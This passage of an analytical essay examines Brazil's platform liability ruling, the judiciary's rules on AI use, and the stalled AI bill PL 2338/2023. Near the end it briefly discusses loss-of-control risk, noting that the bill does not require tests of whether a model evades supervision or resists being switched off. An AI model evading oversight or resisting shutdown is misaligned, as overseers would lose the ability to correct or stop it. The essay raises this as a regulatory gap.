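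Platforms must also publish their own rules on complaints, due process and annual transparency reports, and must keep a legal representative in Brazil. Consumer law governs the liability of online marketplaces. The court excluded strict liability from the whole thesis, rejecting Toffoli's position on that point.

### The revision of June 2026

Thirteen motions for clarification followed, and the court finished deciding them on 17 June 2026, eight months after Barroso retired. Coutinho (2026) reported in *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras* that Edson Fachin, Barroso's successor as president of the STF, announced a unanimous result. The court made the decision final the same day. TRF6, one of Brazil's federal appeal courts, included the adopted text in its bulletin *Informativo N. 074/2026* (2026), which also records who lost on which point.

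Most of the structure stayed the same, but the notice rule changed in two ways. The platform is now jointly liable with the author of the post, so a victim can claim the whole sum from either. Victims will often choose the platform, which is easier to find and has more money. In exchange, a platform that keeps a post up escapes liability if it can show, after a careful review, that there was reasonable doubt about whether the post was illegal. André Mendonça and Kassio Nunes Marques voted against joint liability, and Flávio Dino voted against the exception.

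The court also added civil offences against honour to the court-order rule, which brought the text closer to Barroso's vote. It replaced the "presumption of responsibility" for adverts and bots with a presumption of fault that the platform can rebut. It gave platforms 60 days to implement the duty of care. Baker McKenzie's *Brazil STF clarifies liability framework for application providers* counts the period from 18 June, so it ended in mid-August. The ruling applies from 5 August 2025, including to older posts that stayed online after that date.

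By then President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had also signed two decrees, on 20 May 2026: Decree 12,975, which sets out platforms' duties in more detail, and another on violence against women online. The data protection agency, ANPD, now supervises and enforces these duties, according to Baker McKenzie's *Brazil new rules for internet application providers* (2026). In July an organisation called ABLE asked a court to suspend the decrees. It argues that the government issued them without assessing their impact and that they could favour the largest companies and drive out small platforms, according to Machado da Costa's *Governo regulou big techs no escuro, diz ação* (2026).

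The STF has scheduled another judgment on platform liability for 16 December 2026. According to Jornal de Brasília's *STF marca julgamento sobre responsabilidade de big techs para 16/12* (2026), the judgment concerns new rules that oblige platforms to remove criminal content on their own initiative.

### Three posts, and where Barroso moved

The table applies the revised ruling to three posts and compares the result with the 2023 essay. The essay has two columns because its main text defended the court-order rule, while Barroso's footnote set out the graduated rule he had proposed at Unesco.

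| Post | Ruling, as revised in 2026 | Main text of the 2023 essay | Barroso's 2023 footnote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user calls a city councillor an idiot | Damages only if the platform disobeys a court order | The same | Read literally, the platform removes it unprompted, because insult is a crime |
| A paid advert uses a deepfake of a famous doctor to sell a bogus investment | Fault presumed without any notice, unless the platform proves it acted diligently and in reasonable time | Damages only after a disobeyed court order, unless an exception applies | The platform removes it unprompted, because fraud is a crime |
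| Bots spread a post inciting hatred of black people | Fault presumed without any notice; the platform is also liable if the post got through because of a systemic failure | Court order for damages over the post; supervisors check how the platform handles hate speech and bots | The platform removes it unprompted, because racism is a crime |

In the second case, if the scammer had posted the video as an ordinary user without paying, the platform would risk liability only after someone complained, because fraud is not on the court's list of grave crimes. The notice rule would also apply to the third post if one person had published it without bots and the platform had adequate safeguards.

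Barroso moved a long way from the essay's main text, in which he and his daughter had rejected a general rule that platforms become liable once they receive a notice. About eighteen months after that 2023 text, he voted to apply such a rule to most crimes, and he then joined a thesis that extended it to most civil offences. Liability had generally required a court order, with room for exceptions, but now required one only in exceptional cases.

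Barroso was more cautious in his vote than he had been in the footnote, though. He limited the content that platforms must remove unprompted to a short list, tied that duty to systemic failure and excluded insults from it, which fixes the footnote's worst problems. The court's list also leaves out disinformation as such.

The 2026 exception for reasonable doubt is also close to the footnote, because a platform can now leave a doubtful case to a judge without risking damages if it can prove that the doubt was reasonable. A large company can meet that burden by documenting thousands of reviews, but a small forum may find it cheaper to delete the content.

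### Did the court legislate?

The three dissenters in 2025, Mendonça, Fachin and Nunes Marques, all thought a change this large should come from Congress. Mendonça argued that judges add to public distrust of institutions when they take the lead on questions that belong to Congress. Fachin accepted that platforms needed regulating, but not through a court ruling. Nunes Marques added that liability for a post falls mainly on the person who wrote it. The human rights organisation ARTIGO 19 (2025) likewise describes the STF as having taken on a role that Congress left unfilled.

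Barroso replied that the court had waited a reasonable time for Congress and could not refuse to decide the cases before it. Both appeals had been pending since 2017, according to *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987* in WILMap, a Stanford database of internet law. He also stressed that the court's criteria would last only until Congress passed a law, which the court asked Congress to do in its thesis.

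This is a good answer to part of the objection, because a court that finds a rule unconstitutional has to tell lower courts what to apply instead. But Congress had considered the question in 2014 and chosen the court-order requirement, and declining to change a law is also a decision. Neither appeal involved advertising, bots, terrorism or online marketplaces, and the court could have decided both without requiring annual transparency reports. The dissenters' case is strongest against these additional duties, though some of them are sensible, and weaker against the notice rule for fake profiles, which the Facebook appeal directly raised.

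Although the 2026 vote was unanimous, the TRF6 bulletin still records the dissenters Mendonça and Nunes Marques as partly opposed to the duties on complaints and transparency.

### Will platforms delete too much?

ARTIGO 19 points out that the notice rule was an exception for intimate images and now covers nearly every kind of crime and unlawful act. It worries that platforms will respond by removing too much content and engaging in private censorship. Barroso could hardly dismiss this argument, since the 2023 essay had also made it.

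The incentives seem to favour removal. A platform that wrongly keeps a post may owe damages. If it wrongly removes one under the duty of care, the author can ask a court to restore it, but under the thesis the platform owes no compensation even if the author wins. The safeguards against wrongful removal are the court order for offences against honour, the exception for reasonable doubt and the requirement of due process. Since 2026, the platform or the author has also been able to ask a judge for an interim order to prevent a removal under the duty of care.

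Much depends on how well the exception for honour works in practice. Someone who wants a critical post removed now has a reason to describe it as something other than an insult. The thesis makes this easier than it should be, because its list of grave crimes against women cites a penal code clause that increases the penalty for offences against a woman's honour committed because of her sex. Such an insult therefore falls under both the court-order rule and the duty of care, and the thesis has no rule for which prevails. If the Orkut group appeared today, a lawyer for the teacher could plausibly argue for either rule.

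Even so, the revised ruling is less likely to produce mass deletion than Toffoli's first proposal, which had no general exception for honour and imposed strict liability after a notice. The transparency reports may eventually show how large the problem is, since they must include the extrajudicial notices platforms receive. But to be useful, they would also need to include the number of removals later reversed, which the thesis does not require.

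Barroso remains worried about private power over speech. In November 2026 he called for rules to stop platforms from arbitrarily choosing which voices are heard, according to *Barroso vê redes como ‘espaço público administrado privadamente’ e defende neutralidade* (Gullino, 2026).

### What counts as systemic failure?

The thesis requires the highest level of safety that current technology allows, so the standard rises as detection improves. It specifies no error rate, number of posts or deadline for removal. Baker McKenzie's lawyers conclude that these missing parameters leave "significant room for divergent interpretations". Mendonça, Nunes Marques and Fux wanted the duty of care to apply only where illegality was manifest, but they were outvoted.

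Some vagueness is defensible here, since negligence is also an open standard that courts make more precise case by case. A fixed error rate would be a poor rule because a platform could meet it overall while failing badly on child abuse images. Evidence is a harder problem. A person harmed by one post would have to prove a defect in a system whose data only the company holds, so ordinary damages claims may rarely succeed. A regulator with access to the data is better placed to find such defects, which is why the 2023 essay put systemic duties under outside supervision.

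Brazil now has a federal agency as supervisor, rather than the independent committee that Barroso and Barroso proposed. The decrees may also have widened the platforms' duty. Chambers' *New decrees update the Brazilian Internet Bill of Rights* includes online fraud among the serious crimes that platforms must work to prevent, although the court's list omits it. Adding fraud would help the victims of the deepfake advert, but it would also quickly expand a list that was meant to be closed.

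Confidence in the platforms' own rules had fallen within the court by the time of the ruling. Alexandre de Moraes, another justice in the majority, said in his vote that self-regulation had failed and that platforms wanted to "pose as neutral instruments", according to Correio Braziliense's *Moraes* (2025). The thesis still requires platforms to write their own rules, so it keeps part of Barroso's regulated self-regulation.

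### The American reaction

The ruling came shortly before a dispute with the United States. On 9 July 2025 President Donald Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods in a public letter. In it he attacked the prosecution of Bolsonaro and accused the STF of issuing secret and unlawful censorship orders to American platforms. On 18 July the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, revoked the visas of Moraes, his "allies on the court" and their close relatives. Rubio did not name the allies, but Brazilian officials and newspapers counted Barroso among eight justices affected. The US Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Moraes at the end of the month and lifted them in December.

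The accusations were mainly about Moraes's orders that platforms block particular accounts, sometimes in sealed proceedings, rather than about the June ruling. Critics in Brazil had also objected to those orders. The reported list of justices subject to the visa measures doesn't match the votes on Article 19, since it included Fachin, who had voted to keep the court-order rule, and left out Fux, who had wanted to replace it. The visa measures are therefore poor evidence about whether the ruling amounts to censorship.

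Barroso had answered Trump's letter with an open letter on 13 July, before the visa announcement. He wrote that the accusations were based on an inaccurate understanding of events and that nobody in Brazil was being persecuted. He called the court's solution on platforms moderate and less strict than European regulation.

The European comparison is only partly fair. The European Union's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the STF's thesis has no equivalent. Under European law, a platform also risks liability if it ignores a sufficiently clear notice. But European law forbids governments to impose a general obligation to monitor what users post, and the thesis has no such prohibition. A platform that must immediately remove seven kinds of grave content, without waiting for a complaint, will in practice have to scan a great deal of lawful speech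 to find it.

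## AI rules for the courts and the AI bill in Congress

As president of the STF, Barroso also chaired the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which administers and regulates Brazil's judiciary and sets policy for 91 courts. He could therefore help write binding rules on how judges use AI, but rules for companies required a law, which he could only urge Congress to pass.

### An overloaded judiciary

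Brazilian courts have good reason to want help with their caseload. Barroso and Mello (2025) report in *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário* that more than 80 million cases were pending at the end of 2024 and that the courts received about 39 million new ones that year. Judges decided more cases than they received, but the average case still took four years.

The STF first used AI to sort cases. Victor, launched in 2018, picks out appeals on questions the court has already settled with a binding precedent, so that the court can send them back. VictorIA (2023) groups similar cases so that the justices can decide one and apply the result to the rest. Generative AI raises harder problems because it can write rulings.

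A study commissioned by the CNJ in 2023 found that courts' use of generative AI was still mostly occasional but growing, and that people were turning to free online tools instead of those their courts provided. Some staff were unsure whether this was legal and didn't tell their superiors. A clerk who pastes a confidential file into a public chatbot may expose the parties' data, and a judge who doesn't know that a chatbot wrote a draft has less reason to check it for invented precedents. Lawyers have also relied on precedents invented by AI. In June 2025 an STF panel held that a lawyer had acted in bad faith by citing non-existent decisions after using AI without supervision.

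### What the CNJ's resolution requires

The CNJ's Resolution 615/2025 replaced rules written in 2020, before generative AI became popular. It allows judges to use AI, but only with human supervision proportionate to the risk, and it keeps responsibility with people. An STF panel had already held in 2024 that judges and court staff are personally responsible for decisions issued in their names.

The resolution bans courts from using AI that weighs sensitive personal data to predict crimes or reoffending, or to justify decisions in labour cases. It also bans them from using AI to rank people or recognise emotions. Barroso and Mello explain that predicting reoffending is risky because crime data can make black people look more dangerous when the real difference is the social conditions in which they live.

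Other rules respond to the study. Courts must anonymise data from confidential cases before an AI system processes it, and should preferably do so in other cases. Judges and staff should prioritise tools that their court supplies and monitors. Suppliers may use court data only for purposes the courts have expressly authorised. Courts must classify their systems by risk, audit them, and correct or withdraw any that prove biased.

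The rules are weakest on disclosure. The court's internal system must log each use of AI automatically, but the judge can choose whether to mention it in the decision. This fits badly with the transparency guideline in Barroso and Mello's 2024 essay, since litigants can't contest AI use they don't know about. One possible defense is that judges don't normally say which clerk prepared a draft either. The log will probably also miss a chatbot on a clerk's own phone, which is the kind of hidden use raised as a concern in the study.

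### MARIA and the draft judgment

In 2024 the STF launched MARIA, its first generative AI tool, which helps write case reports, headnotes and summaries. Its developers also added a function that drafts decisions, but Barroso, as president, chose not to release it. He thought this use of AI was not yet mature enough and still lacked a rigorous code of ethics. He expects AI drafting of decisions to become inevitable at some point.

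His caution did not extend to every court. Barroso and Mello list another tool, Gabinete do Juízo, which already drafts decisions as part of a national programme run by the CNJ. They don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a mistake by the STF can bind every lower court. But most of the 80 million cases are in the lower courts, so judges there are probably the most tempted to sign a draft after a quick look.

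The main objection to relying on human supervision is that judges may be tempted to adopt AI drafts without checking them. People tend to trust a machine's answer too much (automation bias). Barroso and Mello accept that the caseload and the way courts measure performance could make this worse, because a judge who adopts the draft saves time and closes more cases. The resolution provides for training and bans unsupervised use, but neither would stop a judge from approving drafts with little review. Courts could learn more by checking how often judges change the drafts, or by inserting deliberate errors to see which judges catch them.

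Human judges are biased too, so it would be unfair to compare AI with a perfectly neutral one. Barroso and Mello trace algorithmic bias to prejudices in past human behaviour, and cite research on cognitive biases in judicial decisions. An auditor can run a system on thousands of similar cases and change only the defendant's race, which nobody can do with a judge. However, a shared tool can repeat the same error across the country, while a judge's prejudice affects only that judge's cases. Human bias is therefore a good reason to test AI in the courts, but not to defer to it.

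### What the AI bill would do

The AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would apply far beyond the courts. Its author, Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, was president of the Senate when it passed there. In his preface to *Inteligência artificial e desafios regulatórios* (2026), Pacheco describes the bill as risk-based regulation, with stricter rules for more dangerous systems.

The Senate's text bans uses that pose an "excessive" risk, such as social scoring by public authorities. It allows high-risk uses under stricter duties, including an impact assessment. High-risk systems include those used in hiring and those that help judges establish facts or apply the law. Most other systems face lighter rules.

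The bill would give anyone affected by an AI system the right to know they are dealing with one, as well as rights to privacy and non-discrimination. If the system is high-risk, they could also ask for an explanation of its decisions, contest them and have a person review them. The data protection agency, ANPD, would coordinate sector regulators in a national system called the SIA.

Much of this matches the guidelines in the 2024 essay, especially those on transparency, human supervision and legal responsibility. Barroso and Mello proposed nothing specific on copyright, but the bill would make companies disclose the protected works they use in training and pay the owners.

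### What it leaves out

The bill does less about disinformation, the subject on which Barroso has written most. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the Senate worked through almost 200 amendments and that the hardest dispute concerned clauses on the integrity of information. It also reported that the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed several passages to get a deal between government and opposition. The final list of high-risk systems omits the algorithms that social networks use to recommend posts, so the bill would do little to regulate the engagement algorithms that Barroso criticised in 2023.

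The bill comes close to contradicting itself on weapons. It bans autonomous weapons but exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence, so the ban would hardly affect the armed forces.

The largest gap is loss of control. Barroso and Mello's 2025 article is clearer about this danger than their earlier essay because it separates consciousness from the singularity, which they define as a possible future in which AI surpasses human intelligence and improves itself so quickly that it escapes human control. They also write that developers admit they should slow down but don't, for fear that competitors will carry on.

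The bill does little to address this. Developers of general-purpose models would have to assess "systemic" risks before a commercial release, but the bill defines these mainly by their effect on fundamental rights. It doesn't specifically require tests of whether a model evades supervision or resists being switched off. It also exempts research and testing of systems that are not yet on the market, when a laboratory could still catch the problem easily. This follows the approach that Barroso and Mello themselves endorsed, which is to regulate results and leave research alone.

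A stricter Brazilian law would still have limited effect because the companies closest to such systems are mostly American and Chinese. It could keep a dangerous model off the Brazilian market but could not end the race that the article describes. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments might end it, but Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set AI regulation aside when they met in late September 2026, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

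### Delay in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, set up a special committee, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a digital rights organisation.

The bill then stalled in June 2026, when Motta postponed the vote because the Chamber was still drafting its text and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By July the vote had slipped until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Meanwhile, companies had to follow the electoral court's strict AI rules for the campaign. On 1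 October Senado Notícias described the bill as under discussion in the Chamber, together with 37 related proposals, and no vote had been reported by early December. If the deputies change the text, it must return to the Senate, whose president, according to Pacheco, has promised to give it priority.

Congress has made more progress on narrower bills. In June 2026 a committee approved a separate bill on consumers' rights that provides for audits for discrimination and human review of automated decisions, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). In early December the Chamber passed a bill on competition in digital markets. Motta stressed that it expressly forbids interference with content moderation or freedom of expression, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. This suggests that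 deputies find it easier to regulate technology companies when a bill does not regulate speech.

### Barroso's public case for regulation

Barroso has publicly argued for AI regulation since before he left the court, though his reported remarks defend the general idea more than this bill's clauses. In June 2025 he called for dialogue and "moderate" rules that protect democracy and fundamental rights. Figueiredo (2025), in *Brazil needs ‘moderate’ AI regulation, Supreme Court president says*, reported that Daniel Arbix, a Google executive on the same panel, agreed that Brazil needed regulation but disagreed about its form. Technology companies commonly take this position, so Barroso has to win the argument over details.

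He offered few details at South Summit Brazil, a technology conference, on 25 March 2026. The business site NeoFeed reports that he named four areas AI would directly affect: jobs, military uses, mass disinformation and the singularity. He doubted that Brazil could turn Uber drivers into programmers. He wanted the law to set "general principles" because the technology changes so fast, and he repeated the warning against excessive regulation from his 2024 essay.

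The bill only partly matches this advice. General principles stay relevant for longer, but companies can't easily tell whether they have complied with them, and regulators can't easily punish breaches. The bill's categories and duties are easier to enforce but more likely to need changing. Barroso also complained at the conference about monopolies in search, social networks and online marketplaces, a problem closer to the subject of the digital markets bill.

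In November 2026, Barroso spoke at an event in Brasília organised by Lide, a business group, and the newspaper Correio Braziliense. President Lula's government and the opposition disagree about regulating AI and platforms, but Barroso was hopeful. He told reporters that people of good faith, whether conservative or progressive, "are capable of building consensus" (Lima, 2026, *Barroso vê 'boa-fé' para regular IA apesar de divergências*). His examples were child pornography and encouragement of suicide, on which almost everyone already agrees. The Senate's dispute was about disinformation, where good faith has not been enough to produce agreement.

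The electoral court had fined Meta R$7.5 million the day before for disobeying its orders during the presidential campaign. Barroso declined to comment on the fine because he had not read the decision, but said regulation needed clear transparency criteria to avoid becoming a tool of censorship. He also described social networks as a privately run public space, according to Gullino.

He also repeated the aeroplane comparison. He said that AI might take over the world if it had a will of its own, and that scientists put the chance of this at 10%. This is less precise than the version in his 2024 essay, because the survey behind the figure did not ask about machines with a will of their own. It is also an odd argument for Brazilian regulation, because the main bill barely deals with that risk.

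### Too strict or too weak?

Business critics fear the bill could harm innovation. An article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) warned that a law meant to give companies predictability could create uncertainty instead if the Chamber left the text unchanged. Before the Senate vote, the IAB, a lawyers' institute, had accepted the need for a law in its *Parecer* but cautioned against legislating on something people did not yet understand.

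Risk tiers partly address this criticism, because a company with a harmless product would have little to do. But a small company whose only product is a hiring tool would still face many of the same duties as a much larger competitor. Pacheco says that Brazil avoided copying the "extensive and rigid" European law, but Barroso and Mello see the bill as moving towards European standards. The critics gained some support in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed relaxing its AI Act, with later deadlines for high-risk systems and fewer demands on smaller companies. Brazil could adopt similar relief for small companies without giving up the rights of the people affected.

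Some civil society groups want more from the law. Responding to the original bill, Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023) argued that developers should have an active duty to build transparency and diversity into a system from the design stage, or AI would entrench racism and other structural discrimination. The argument is persuasive for high-risk systems, because a right to contest a decision helps only those who suspect that something went wrong. A rejected black job applicant usually can't see that the software also rejected most other black applicants. An impact assessment can find such a pattern, as long as someone independent checks the assessment.

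Xavier (2026), in *Política de IA não pode se limitar à regulação*, argues that the debate expects too much of regulation and that governments must also provide infrastructure, data and training. Barroso and Mello would probably agree about training, since they want governments to help workers whom AI displaces. The STF has held that Congress breached the constitution by failing to legislate on protecting workers from automation.

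### Should a judge argue for laws?

Barroso was still president of the STF when he called for AI regulation in June 2025, and the court might later have to rule on such a law. Political parties and other bodies can challenge a new Brazilian law directly before the STF, which does not generally apply its ordinary recusal rules to these challenges. A company that wanted to contest the AI law could reasonably have wondered whether he had already made up his mind.

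His defence would be that he supported regulation in general, and that a judge can think a law necessary and still find one of its clauses unconstitutional. He also had a legitimate public role in AI policy as chair of the CNJ. This defence is reasonable, but the timing made it less convincing, because he was debating regulation with a Google executive ten days before the STF ruled on platform liability in a case to which Google was a party. He had cast his vote six months earlier, so the panel is unlikely to have changed it. But it harmed the appearance of impartiality, which matters more for a court that many conservatives already distrust.

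The CNJ's rules involve a similar overlap, because the STF can review what the CNJ does and the same person presides over both. That overlap comes from the constitution, not from anything Barroso chose to say. He retired in October 2025, so he can now campaign for an AI law with no prospect of having to rule on it.
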